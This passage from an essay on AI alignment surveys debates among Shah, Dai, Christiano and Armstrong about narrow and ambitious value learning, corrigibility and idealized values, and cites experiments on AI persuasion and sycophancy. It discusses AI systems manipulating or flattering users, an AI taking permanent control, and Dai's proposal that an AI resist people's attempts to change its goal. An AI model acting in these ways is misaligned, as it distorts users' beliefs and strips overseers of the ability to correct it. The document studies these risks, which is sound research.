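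Shah mostly agreed. He expected the AI to have some idea of terminal values. It could predict that its users didn't want to die, probably wanted conscious life to continue, and probably preferred happiness to suffering, but it could not turn this into a function to maximize. He said he much preferred the corrigibility description to any other account of his view, though it still seemed slightly wrong in a way he could not identify. He also did not object to the AI trying to learn his terminal goals, as long as it allowed for his not knowing them yet.

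Dai complained that learning this much had taken a lot of guessing, and that the series should have explained these hopes when it introduced the term. Shah accepted the criticism. He had left the hopes out because they were much vaguer than the rest of what he had written.

Later that year, Dai accused Christiano of using "short-term preferences" in two senses. The phrase seemed to mean very limited wishes, such as scheduling an appointment, when Christiano argued that his AI would be safe, but it seemed to include acquiring flexible influence when he argued that the AI could compete with others. Christiano answered that he meant what a person would want in the near term after reflection. He said that "narrow" was a separate term he used only for value learning, but admitted that he had mixed the two in the post on act-based agents after Dai quoted it. He now saw narrow value learning mainly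 as one training step within a larger system, and did not expect it to produce a safe and competitive AI on its own.

Dai recorded the outcome in *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019), a guide to Christiano's plan for training AI through repeated rounds of human and machine assistance. One entry, which bears directly on Shah's hope, is that an AI that acts on what people would want after reflection may not be corrigible even if it correctly learns that they want it to be corrigible now. It might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that they would prefer something else on reflection. So learning someone's preferences, however narrow, is not enough to make an AI accept correction.

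### A food recommender, an assistant and an adviser

Dai's questions seriously weaken the idea that a narrow learner can do without terminal values. They do less to weaken the idea that an AI should not maximize those values, as three systems of increasing scope show.

A food recommender is narrow by anyone's standard. It can predict what someone will order from a familiar menu without a theory of what they ultimately want, but it needs to tell means from ends once it suggests anything new. Marklund and colleagues describe a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her AI should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. If the AI gets this wrong, she has one disappointing meal and can then correct it.

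A personal assistant with access to someone's calendar and bank account has to weigh goals from different parts of life against one another. It can move a meeting without knowing much about its user, unless the only free slot clashes with a daughter's school play. Christiano would still have called this narrow, since the user sets the goals and would recognize most of the mistakes. The assistant would come well above the food recommender in Shah's ranking. Dai's question about dollars is also most practical for this system, because it may have to act before its user wakes up.

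An adviser on life goals has to learn much of what an ambitious value learner would. Shah placed a system that finds someone's life goals and helps achieve them near the general end of his scale. If such a system also acted on its conclusions without asking, it would do nearly everything Christiano meant by the ambitious approach, whereas if it only gave advice, the person could still reject its conclusions or change their mind.

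The adviser thus has to know more about people's ends than the recommender does, but the amount increases gradually between them, with no obvious place to draw a line. There is a clearer difference between an AI that uses this knowledge to help people decide and one that acts on it without them. That difference can hold even if the AI knows a great deal about terminal values, but only while people can still judge its advice.

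## The objection that narrow value learning only postpones the problem

An adviser that leaves decisions to people relies on their ability to judge its advice, and a powerful AI would change the world in which they judge it. In December 2018, Armstrong argued in "Why we need a theory of human values" that the practical ways of finding out what people want work only because most of life is fairly ordinary. A powerful AI would make it much less ordinary. If he was right, narrow value learning gives people more time, but they will still have to work out what human values are.

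### Measures that agree in ordinary life

Armstrong described four kinds of method an AI could use. It could look at revealed preferences, meaning what people's choices suggest they want, assuming they are fairly rational. This method would imply that the chess champion Garry Kasparov was trying to beat the computer Deep Blue, rather than trying to lose and playing excellent chess by accident. The AI could also use stated preferences, or emotions such as regret and joy. Or it could follow a procedure for constructing people's values, for example by working out what they would conclude after long reflection in good conditions.

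These methods measure different things, but in everyday life they mostly give the same answer. Someone who regrets a holiday will probably complain about it and go somewhere else next year. Armstrong compared this to a town with only two kinds of weather, bright sunshine and snowstorms. In this town, air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover or temperature alone is enough to tell what the weather is like. The residents could use a thermometer to measure cloud cover, and it would mislead them only when the climate changed and they had their first warm, cloudy day.

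Suppose an AI invents a headset that makes anyone who wears it completely content. Most people say beforehand that they would never want to spend their lives in one. Those who try it never take it off, and they feel no regret, because the headset removes all unpleasant feelings. Stated preferences count against the headset, while revealed preferences and the absence of regret count in its favour. People's conclusions after long reflection might depend on whether they had tried it.

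Armstrong thought some unfamiliar situations were worth seeking. A world without absolute poverty would be very different from the one in which these measures came to agree, but people would want a powerful AI to bring it about.

### Choosing a measure already takes a theory

Armstrong thought that asking which measure to follow when they disagree was the wrong question, because the measures would no longer match one another, let alone anything deeper. A rule for choosing among them would have to pick whichever best fits human values in the new situation, which requires an account of what human values are. In the headset case, an AI could predict all four measures perfectly and still be unable to determine whether it should hand out headsets.

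The measures also fail in ordinary life. In 1919, some of the Chicago White Sox baseball players were trying to lose, so anyone who assumed they wanted to win would have been wrong about their goals. People in political debates and courtrooms don't always say what they want, and people pay to be frightened by films. Most of us recognize such cases easily, so Armstrong changed his comparison and imagined that the town's instruments disagree only at weekends, when the residents can ignore the readings.

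Nobody has a calendar like that for human values. People can often sense when someone is not being honest, but programmers would have to turn such intuitions into explicit rules, which is very hard. People also disagree about these intuitions. Armstrong noted that some economists deny that mental illness exists, while psychiatrists and most other people think it does. Programmers would have to use judgement to add exceptions, decide when those exceptions fail, and then fix them. The cases could multiply quickly. In one reader's example, ten sensors that can each read too low, too high or just right have 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 possible combinations.

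Armstrong concluded that researchers need a theory, and he was already working on one that would build a person's values out of many smaller preferences.

Another reader suggested using several measures together, since each fails in its own way. For most estimation questions, the reader would bet on the average of 50 untrained people over any single expert forecaster. Armstrong agreed that several measures were better than one, but asked what would count as a failure. His question matters because a forecast has a true figure around which people's errors can cancel out, while values may not. Averaging "always wear the headset" with "never wear it" means wearing it for half the day, which may suit nobody.

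The same reader also tentatively suggested that an AI should act only when a large majority of preferences measured in different ways support the action. This seems more promising, because an AI can notice a disagreement and stop without having a theory of values. But the reader admitted that such a rule might not permit any action. The rule also gives no protection if the measures agree only because the AI has influenced them all.

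Dai objected that long reflection is unlike the other measures. People who reflect in good conditions would be trying to find out what human values are, so we have some reason to trust their answer even in strange circumstances. Armstrong replied that they might go wrong in ways we can already describe, for example through social pressure, so their conclusions could not serve as the definition of human values.

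Armstrong's position was less demanding than his title suggests. One reader thought partial progress might be enough, as long as the people who finished the work began with knowledge of the most critical considerations. Armstrong agreed, adding only that a theory was a direct way to settle some of them.

### An answer that nobody writes down

Armstrong argued more broadly in his 2019 research agenda that if AI determines most of humanity's future, the questions about human values will have been settled, even if nobody wrote the answers down. Suppose governments let AI systems set most public budgets. None of the systems contains a definition of a good life, but every budget divides money among hospitals, schools and projects that will benefit people not yet born. Over several decades, those decisions become an answer to what matters, whether or not anyone chose it.

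The IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, observed that most widely used AI systems already rest on the assumption, sometimes unstated, that following human preferences means following human values. But philosophical and empirical work distinguishes several kinds of preference, which reflect people's needs to different degrees.

Armstrong's claim does not by itself show that anyone has to write down what matters before building the AI. One can describe any future as an answer to the question of what matters, just as any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

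Armstrong himself also limited the claim. He told the Future of Life Institute that any sensible alignment would require much of his agenda "directly or indirectly", and admitted that this phrase was "doing a lot of the work". He excluded tool AIs, which people use without handing control to them, and collections of software services like those Shah had suggested.

In another 2019 post, Armstrong supposed that researchers had aligned an AI with human values and asked how they might have done it. One of his four routes was a grounded definition of human preferences. A reader thought two of the other routes depended on such a definition. In the reader's view, researchers who relied on rough substitutes for human values could not otherwise tell how accurate the substitutes were, and researchers who built an AI to have little impact on the world would need to know which kinds of impact people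 care about. Another reader disagreed about low-impact AI. Armstrong clarified that such an AI would need to learn only some human values. For example, it would need to know that people mind a broken vase more than a disturbed speck of dust, but not what they ultimately want from life.

Armstrong argued against relying on tools indefinitely because they work only while human judgement is good enough to keep the outcomes good. As AI becomes more powerful, people will face unfamiliar situations in which their judgement is less reliable, and AI will become better at manipulating them. He warned that this change "may sneak up on us". He wanted researchers to list the unsolved problems early, so that people could tell when trusting their own judgement was no longer safe.

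The budget example shows why people might miss the change. In the first year, officials read every proposal and reject a third of them. Ten years later, the proposals concern institutions and technologies that AI systems designed, and officials reject almost none. The rejection rate would fall whether the AI had learned what the officials want or the officials had lost the ability to see what is wrong.

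Dai and Shah disagreed about how much warning people would get. Shah expected people's quick intuitions to be badly wrong in very unfamiliar environments, but thought explicit reasoning might detect this. He pointed out that such reasoning already works well far outside the environment in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and Dai doubted that the check would hold against something much better at exploiting it than humans are. Cults and conspiracy theories suggest that humans can already get past this check sometimes. Shah's evidence is reassuring about unfamiliar environments, but less so about an AI that is trying to persuade people.

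### The case for leaving it until later

Shah gave his most direct reply in December 2018, when Dai asked why so few researchers were discussing whether people's values would be reliable in new circumstances. Shah said that researchers who hope to scale up safety along with capability do not have to deal with this yet, and can "outsource it to the future". He thought their approach was much more tractable than solving the full problem in one go. He had raised a version of the same worry himself with the Future of Life Institute that month.

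On this approach, each generation of AI only needs to be safe enough for the power it has. Researchers might make an email assistant safe, learn from its mistakes, and apply the lessons to a system that manages a company's purchasing. What people would want in a radically different world becomes a practical question only when a system is about to create one. By then, researchers should know more about such systems and may have better AI to help them.

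Dai accepted the logic but thought researchers should at least acknowledge that the problem exists and will need solving. Shah agreed. He said writing for the public takes a lot of time, and guessed that most researchers would say in private that the problem was worth thinking about.

Shah also doubted how much a theory could achieve. In *Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues*, an issue of his newsletter, he strongly agreed with Armstrong that nobody should combine today's measures into a fixed account of human preferences and optimize it over the long term. But he thought a theory might be just as specialized to present circumstances as the measures are, though he admitted that this was hard to predict without knowing the theory. He still preferred not to build a long-term optimizer at all.

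This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to settle human values permanently. It is a weaker answer to Armstrong's warning about human judgement, because an AI with no long-term goals could still help people transform their world within a few years.

A commenter on Armstrong's 2019 post offered a different argument for waiting. A superintelligent AI will be able to work out human preferences, so its designers only have to give it an incentive to learn and satisfy them. Armstrong replied that this was his aim, but that his result with Mindermann showed how difficult it was. The commenter thought the result showed that it was hard to program a system specifically to infer preferences, but not that it was hard to have a generally capable AI learn about them along with everything else. The commenter argued that such an AI would surely know what people wanted it to do, even if it did not care.

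Armstrong disagreed. An AI can find out what people say they want, or what they would agree they want on reflection, but "what humans want" is not a defined fact about the world until somebody adds assumptions. The commenter seems to be right about everyday cases, because the measures agree and the AI can use any of them. The headset case is harder because the AI knows how people would choose, speak and feel, but its designers have not told it which of these counts as wanting something.

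Another commenter thought that leaving the work to a superintelligent AI avoided the problem, because it assumed that the AI would stay aligned while working out the answer. This commenter compared the present understanding of values to the foundations of mathematics about 120 years earlier, when the theory mostly worked but broke down at its limits. The commenter who favoured waiting replied that a good future might well require people to work out their preferences, but that this would not explain why they had to do so before building superintelligent AI.

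### When waiting pays

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows what the timing depends on. Suppose researchers who had to define human values today would have a 30% chance of doing it well enough, and that in 20 years the chance would be 80%. Suppose also that each year of waiting carries a fixed risk of an irreversible mistake, such as an AI taking permanent control in pursuit of something nobody wants. Waiting succeeds only if people avoid such a mistake for 20 years and researchers then get the definition right:

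chance of success after waiting = (1 − yearly risk)<sup>20</sup> × 0.8.

At a yearly risk of 1%, people have about an 82% chance of getting through the 20 years, so their overall chance of success is about 65%, more than twice what it would be today. At 6%, the chance of getting through falls to about 29% and the overall chance to about 23%, so waiting is worse. The two options are equally good at a yearly risk of about 4.8%.

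A shorter delay may be better than either. If the chance of defining values well rises by 2.5 percentage points a year and the yearly risk is 6%, the best plan is to wait about four years. The chance of success is then 0.4 × 0.94<sup>4</sup>, or about 31%.

The main dispute is probably over the size of the yearly risk. Shah assumes that safety can keep up with capability, which would keep the risk low. Armstrong's warning implies that the risk could rise without anyone noticing. Even a few bad years would matter. If the yearly risk is 1% for 15 years and 15% for five, waiting gives about 31%, hardly better than acting today.

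The two sides can also disagree about how much the chance of success would improve, since it will rise only if somebody does the work. If everyone leaves the problem to the future and the chance reaches only 40%, waiting gives an overall chance of about 33%, even at a yearly risk of 1%. AI might speed up the work, but *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts no clear gap between when AI can do expert-level AI research by itself and when powerful AI agents are deployed at scale. If that is right, the help would arrive at about the same time as the danger.

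The calculation makes the choice look starker than it is, because researchers can start on a theory now without giving it to an AI to maximize, but this leaves them less time for other work. The commenter who favoured waiting asked why anyone should work on a theory of preferences rather than on something like ways to detect optimization. Suppose, in the 1% case, that early work on a theory raises the eventual chance of success from 80% to 85% but takes people away from work that keeps AI systems safe. The early work is then worth doing only if the yearly risk stays below about 1.3%.

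The two commenters eventually agreed that some people should work on a theory, and neither wanted to push others into switching. They still disagreed about whether safe AI required a theory.

*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* takes up a similar dispute about the problems that would remain even if AI did what its developers intended. It argues that people who favour direct research on these problems should make the case for it instead of taking it for granted. It also considers other approaches, including pausing frontier AI development and building human-level AI assistants first. In terms of the toy calculation, a pause could lower the yearly risk while people kept thinking. Assistants would have to improve the chance of success enough to offset any risk they added.

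## The objection that good long-term outcomes need idealized values

Putting off ambitious value learning works only if people remain good judges of what they want in the meantime. In two posts of December 2018, "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" and "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", Wei Dai argued that AI could damage that judgement even if it did exactly what its users asked. On this view, an AI that serves people's present wishes may lead them to a bad future, because a good future depends on their idealized values, the ones they would hold after careful reflection.

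### People can fail as machine learning systems do

Machine learning systems fail under distributional shift and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake. For instance, a faint pattern added to a photograph can make a program mistake a panda for a gibbon. Dai argued that human values probably have similar weaknesses. Dai had previously thought of people as having something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning suggested a worse problem, that people may judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of situations and badly outside it.

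Dai called the results human safety problems, and thought an AI could cause them while sincerely trying to help. It could give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, or offer pleasures that are irresistible to part of their motivation. It could answer a user's moral question with a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. Searching for what someone likes most is also risky. A music service that tries ten songs on a listener will probably find one they enjoy, but a system that designs and tests ten million experiences may find something closer to a drug. Dai accepted that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but expected AI to speed up the technology more than people's understanding of how to handle it.

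One reader asked how values could be wrong by their own standard. A program can mislabel a picture of a panda because the picture shows a panda whatever the program answers, but a person's values seem to have nothing comparable to get wrong. Dai had no formal answer, but thought that values give nearly random results outside the range where they make sense, and that it would be odd to treat those results as what someone really wants. The reader replied that all terminal values are arbitrary, since nobody has a further reason for them. Dai thought some were more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain.

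Dai also suggested that people's values apply to their mental picture of the world, so a flaw in that picture can mislead them. For example, ineffective charities may exploit the part of the brain that estimates how much good a gift will do. This case is easier than the others because donors who learned the facts would agree they had made a mistake.

The same reader expected an AI with its user's values to share the user's wish to avoid corruption, and to foresee the danger better than the user could. Dai replied that many users have no such wish, so their AI would not try very hard to prevent it. Even a careful AI might not know how to answer a moral question, or how to ask its user about it without influencing the answer. An AI that was too cautious would do little or make poor but "safe" choices, while a less cautious one might corrupt the user despite its efforts.

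Other people's AI systems could also corrupt someone's values on purpose. Dai expected attackers to have the advantage, because an AI can learn to persuade by checking whether its targets change their minds. A defending AI has no comparable test for telling manipulation from useful discussion. People with simple, settled values could have their AI block every message that might change those values, but this would not suit people who are unsure of their values, because they need to keep listening to others.

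One reply was that a defender as capable as the attacker could predict a message's effect equally well, but the defender would still need a standard for deciding which effects were harmful. *Decoupling deliberation from competition* discusses another possibility, which is for people to agree not to manipulate one another. If a society could define manipulation and enforce such agreements, it might not need a full theory of how to reason about values. Almost nobody seems to be working on this.

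### Deliberation may be safe only because people cannot act on every conviction

Christiano had argued that an AI could learn enough about people's preferences to help them deliberate, even if it could not learn their ultimate values. Dai pointed out that this assumes people have good preferences about deliberation. Perhaps deliberation works only because of the limits people face.

Dai imagined someone who wants to become 100% certain that God exists before thinking any further. Today nobody can alter their own mind this way, so the person has to keep thinking and may eventually realize that complete certainty is a bad idea. An AI that could alter the person's brain would remove this protection.

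Probability theory shows why the change would be so hard to undo. Suppose someone is 99% sure of a claim and meets evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is false. Their confidence should fall to about 91%, and after three independent pieces of such evidence it should be about 9%. For someone who starts at 100%, the calculation is

P(claim | evidence) = (1 × *p*) / (1 × *p* + 0 × *q*) = 1,

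where *p* and *q* are the chances of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. As long as *p* is above zero, no evidence makes any difference.

Dai's other example was an AI safety researcher who had learned about updatelessness, roughly the policy of sticking to the plan one would have chosen before learning anything about one's situation. The researcher resolved to be updateless from then on, but a few years later was glad that it had been impossible to make a binding commitment.

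These cases are awkward for the narrow aim because the person sincerely wants the change. Christiano's narrow learner corrects mistakes that its user would recognize, but the believer does not think certainty is a mistake, and after the change would be unable to think so. Designers could forbid an AI to make irreversible changes to anyone's mind. That would prevent the believer's change, but it probably wouldn't stop someone from gradually surrounding themselves with AI advisers who always agree.

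One commenter thought, contrary to Dai, that reflection is the dangerous part and instinct is the check on it. For example, someone whose grand theory of society implies killing a whole class of people may still feel instinctively that this is wrong. Dai answered with the example of a computer game in which creatures that seem sentient have accidentally evolved. Dai asked whether it is all right to save the game and switch it off, and whether it matters if the player never means to restart it or if identical creatures are living in other copies. Instinct gives little guidance on these questions, and always leaving the game running could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but saw no alternative to learning to do it better.

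### Learning how people want to reflect before learning their values

In the comments on Shah's definition of ambitious value learning, Dai had suggested a way for it to use reflection. The AI would first learn from a person, as they are now, how they want their life to go while they work out what they value. They might want a safe and supportive place to think, other people to talk to, and some help from the AI, with nothing else trying hard to influence them. The AI would then work out a range of future lives that fit these wishes, and learn the person's full utility function only from those lives.

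This would avoid learning from someone whom addiction or propaganda had already changed. But Shah pointed out that it has its own mistake model, in which anything a person does might be a mistake except what they say about how they want their life to go. He thought this model was better than most, and possibly good enough, but it could still be wrong. For example, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but they might be better off if they let an AI argue with them about what they care about.

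Dai agreed that people were almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their lives to go, and gave a personal example. Dai wanted autonomy only because there was no safe way to let an AI make such arguments. If there were, Dai might let the AI make them, to avoid the trouble of working everything out alone. Shah replied that a slightly wrong mistake model might still lead to a great future.

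Dai's own example is also a problem for the two-stage proposal. If the AI asks the believer how they want to reflect, the believer says they want to be certain of God first. If the designers overrule that answer, they are relying on their own view of good reflection.

The order in which people hear arguments may also matter. Someone who hears one convincing moral argument but not another may end up with different life goals from someone who hears only the second. Shah thought this was broadly correct. The lives in the second stage might therefore lead to several sets of values, and the AI would need a way to choose among or combine them.

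In December, Dai proposed another way to use idealized values. An AI's ultimate goal could refer to what a group of idealized people would conclude after reflection. These might be detailed computer simulations of real people, living together in familiar surroundings where nobody could manipulate them. The simulations would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would begin by learning from actual people. Later it could work out the idealized people's conclusions directly, even if the actual people had been corrupted by then.

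Shah worried that people in such sheltered conditions would be poor judges of experiences they had never had. He gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was acceptable as an interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it. Shah dropped the objection once he understood that the idealized people could choose to have any experience when they felt ready.

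A more serious problem is that the AI would have to guard against the people it was working with, since any of them might become corrupted without the AI noticing. Dai said it should resist attempts by actual people to change its ultimate goal. Such an AI would lack much of what Shah wanted from a corrigible one, and if the designers had described the idealized people badly, nobody could correct the mistake.

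### How far explicit reasoning protects people

Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. Besides his point that explicit reasoning already works far from the environment people evolved in, he noted that adversarial examples usually make a program err on inputs very close to those it was trained on. Even so, he agreed on balance that there are probably arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

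Dai thought people might eventually reach correct judgements through explicit reasoning if they had enough time and friendly companions to talk with. But such reasoning is often wrong in the short run, and perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever succeed. Dai was also unsure what people should do when intuition and reasoning disagree about values, since feeling confused does not tell them which to follow.

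Dai also asked whether machine learning researchers had tried using different kinds of systems to check one another. Shah said that adversarial examples made for one neural network tend to fool networks with other designs, so combining networks mostly doesn't help. Intuition and reasoning may differ more than two neural networks do, but a person's wish to believe something can affect both.

Shah's evidence comes from changes that took generations, during which people could make mistakes and learn from them. It gives less reason for confidence if AI changes people's circumstances within a few years.

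### Whether moral reflection converges

Dai's proposals depend on people wanting to find out whether their moral beliefs are right. In "Morality is Scary" (December 2021), Dai doubted that most people want this. AI alignment researchers tend to assume that people suspect they are confused about morality and are willing to resolve the confusion by reasoning. Dai thought this was true of moral philosophers and the researchers themselves, but of few others.

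Dai quoted at length from Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which describes morality as largely a way of gaining status. Storr cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. This is weak evidence for his theory, because many donors give a kidney to a relative and could hardly stay anonymous.

If Storr is right, people who ask an AI to make them more moral may partly be asking for fewer doubts about what they already believe. Whole communities could then do what Dai's believer wanted to do alone. Dai has since added that the problem is hard to discuss, because people lose status when they admit to holding moral views for the sake of status.

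One commenter replied that almost everyone, including philosophers, plays these games, but that the games affect only the values people profess. In the commenter's view, people's real values are largely genetic and do not change, and an AI that learned them could at least give everyone a private utopia, as isolated from other people's as they liked.

Dai roughly guessed that such a future would be midway, on a logarithmic scale, between a worthless future and the best possible one. If the worthless future scores 1 and the best scores 10<sup>20</sup>, the midpoint is 10<sup>10</sup>, one ten-billionth of the best. This shortfall matters greatly to a utilitarian, who wants as much good as possible, but the commenter was not a utilitarian and thought hardly anyone was. Dai was not one either, but thought something close to utilitarianism might be right and did not want to rule it out in advance.

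In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (April 2022), Dai applied these doubts to Christiano's case for corrigible AI. Christiano had argued that an AI with a slightly wrong copy of its overseer's values will tend to preserve the error. A corrigible AI instead tries to correct its errors, because even a rough model of what the overseer wants includes the overseer's wish for a better model. Many imperfect starting points therefore lead to the same good result, and the set of these starting points is called a "basin of attraction".

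Dai replied by treating the overseer and the AI as one agent, which may also start with distorted values. The overseer might give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against it, or prefer advisers who agree, and a corrigible AI would serve those preferences too. The pair will reach good values only if human values have a broad basin of attraction of their own. If they do, an ambitious value learner may not need an exact copy of them either, and Christiano's argument is a weaker reason to prefer corrigibility.

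Dai's argument works best against an ambitious learner that keeps reflecting, because one that fixes its utility function early cannot benefit from a broad basin of attraction, even if it starts close.

One commenter expected a broad basin as long as people were careful. People could build an AI that studies values much as they do and checks its own reasoning for mistakes, using its best current idea of what a mistake is. If it started close enough to sound principles, it might remove errors faster than it added them. Dai asked how likely humanity was to be that careful when, on a generous estimate, the equivalent of three people worked full-time on the relevant questions about AI. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai later wrote that at least one of the risks that remain even without an AI takeover probably cannot be reduced to an acceptable level without pausing AI development for a long time,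 perhaps several decades.

Another commenter thought that bad values would be a lasting disaster only if they became permanent, and that corrigibility helps to prevent this. Dai disagreed, because overseers who dislike having their beliefs challenged might use a corrigible AI to make those beliefs permanent. Researchers could perhaps notice this danger with a value learner by inspecting what it had learned about people's attitudes to reflection.

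Nobody in the discussion had direct evidence on whether reflection converges. One participant reported that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it did, but hadn't had a chance to ask him why. Another suggested a partial test, which would survey people before a retreat for moral reflection and check whether their answers predicted the conclusions they reached.

*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* holds that the term "idealized values" is meaningful even if there is no objective morality. But if the same person would reach very different values on different occasions, the term does not pick out a single set of values.

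### Evidence that AI changes people's beliefs

A commenter also replied to Dai that each new version of a corrigible AI would study the same people afresh, so errors would accumulate only if the AI changed those people. The commenter thought the AI would have to go far out of its way to do that. But recent experiments suggest that changing people's opinions is fairly easy, at least for a while.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people to short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, which newer language models have long since surpassed. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without them, it was about as persuasive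 as people were.

In the much larger experiments reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. This is a problem for Shah's safeguard because people who change their minds in response to apparent facts are reasoning explicitly, but they cannot check every fact during a conversation.

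About two-fifths of the effect remained a month later. But the models were trying to persuade, so the experiments are mainly evidence about deliberate manipulation, and weaker evidence about an AI that corrupts its users while trying to help them.

Studies of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree with users, come closer to that problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. An AI trained on such ratings would learn to give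 people the agreement they liked, with some harm to their relationships.

In *Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They searched for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by telling the user what to think of someone else's character. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, although that can still be many people when a system has millions of users. Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more favourably than others. The researchers could not see what happened to users afterwards, so they measured the potential for harm rather than lasting changes in users' values.

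AI can also move people towards the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Researchers can call this an improvement because they can check the theories' claims. They have no such test for a change in someone's values, and none of these experiments followed people long enough to learn whether they would still endorse their new views after years of reflection.

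## Armstrong's programme for constructing a person's utility function

Dai wanted to base an AI's goal on what people would conclude after long reflection, but nobody knows what those conclusions would be. Armstrong's June 2019 agenda starts instead from a person's current preferences and describes how to combine them into one utility function. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* had already posed the task of extracting one consistent reward function from a single person's inconsistent preferences.

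The AI first finds the many small preferences in a person's mind and works out how the person would answer questions they have never considered. It then generalizes these preferences, weights them and adds them up, lets the person's preferences about their own preferences change the weights, and checks the result for disasters. Armstrong put the chance that this route would lead to safe AI at 10% or more, and was 95% sure that some of the ideas would help other approaches. He saw many missing details but no large conceptual hole, though he added that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference could have said the same about their plan to develop AI over a summer.

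### Preferences inside a person's mental models

Armstrong's basic unit is the partial preference. This is a judgement that one version of a situation is better than another when everything else stays the same, and it is made within the person's mental picture of that situation. Someone planning to see a film may picture going alone or with a friend, and prefer going with the friend. The picture contains the film, the two people and almost nothing else, so an AI can't derive a general rule from it. Judgements that an action was a mistake or that somebody is dangerous also count. Each partial preference has a weight, which measures how strongly the person feels.

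Armstrong had shown that behaviour does not determine values, and he hoped to get around this result by looking inside the mind. A woman who always takes cake behaves the same whether she prefers cake or salad, but she would picture a different lunch as the better one in each case.

The AI still needs an assumption, because no fact about the brain establishes that these judgements are what she really wants. Armstrong called this a normative assumption and wrote that "the universe does not compel us" to make it. The assumption also conflicts with some versions of functionalism, the view that what matters about a mental state is the role it plays, because under the assumption two minds that behave identically could have different preferences.

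One advantage of the assumption is that it explains why other measures fail. In the White Sox players' own mental models, for instance, losing was the better outcome. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that an AI can generalize much more easily from an explanation of errors than from a list of them. An AI given the explanation that stated preferences fail when people have a reason to hide what they think may recognize a case its designers never listed.

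To use a person's mental models, an AI must know what the symbols in them refer to. Armstrong proposed testing this empirically. If researchers suspect that a pattern of brain activity means "rabbit", they can check whether it predicts that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to mention one. If they think another pattern means hunger but it appears only during sex, they have misread it. They would also have to avoid choosing complicated patterns that match the outside world by coincidence.

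This test seems harder to apply to "better" than to rabbits, since there is nothing outside the person's head to compare it with. An AI that confused "better" with "worse" would infer the opposite values. Armstrong would probably answer by using situations where people have little reason to lie, because what they say then is good evidence of what they think. He told the Future of Life Institute that this half of the project was more important, although readers mostly had opinions about the other half.

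### Questions the AI mostly cannot ask

People have few preferences in mind at any moment. Someone absorbed in explaining an idea isn't thinking about music or politics, but could answer questions about either. *One-step hypothetical preferences* defines these accessible preferences using short hypothetical interventions, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background, that make the person picture a situation and judge it. The person's preferences over, say, a week are all the judgements that any such intervention would have produced if it had been the first that week. It has to be the first because an earlier one might have changed the person's mind.

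Nobody could run all these experiments on one person, so the AI would have to estimate the results. The questions can have strange premises, such as "Imagine that you and your family are in space", but they must be short, because a long story could sway the listener. One could ask whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a tribe of them today. Armstrong wanted people's first reactions, because people can be brought to endorse almost anything in the right circumstances, if necessary by drugs or brain surgery. He also gave less weight to answers about extreme situations, where people's ordinary concepts may no longer fit.

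In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), Armstrong imagined someone deciding how much to pay for a small violin. The person's hypothetical answers vary widely around an average of about 5.5. They differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change if the question mentions that the violin is handmade. An AI could take the average, or try to find out which time of day best represents the person and whether the liking for handmade things is genuine. A real AI could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed, so it would have to learn how the person values objects in general and apply that pattern to the violin.

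One reader asked whether such questions reveal preferences or create them, since someone might answer the Neanderthal question at random and then defend the answer to stay consistent. Armstrong thought they did a bit of both. He expected the answers to be less consistent than answers to everyday questions, but not random, and he thought the pattern of contradictions was informative. The tendency to defend an answer after giving it does not matter if the AI only estimates the answer and never asks the question.

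Another reader doubted that further questions taint the data, because people's opinions usually become more valid when they think for longer. Dai had defended long reflection on similar grounds, and Armstrong partly allows for it. If someone now wishes to be guided by what they would conclude after years of thought, that wish is a present preference and is included in the synthesis.

### Extending preferences to new situations

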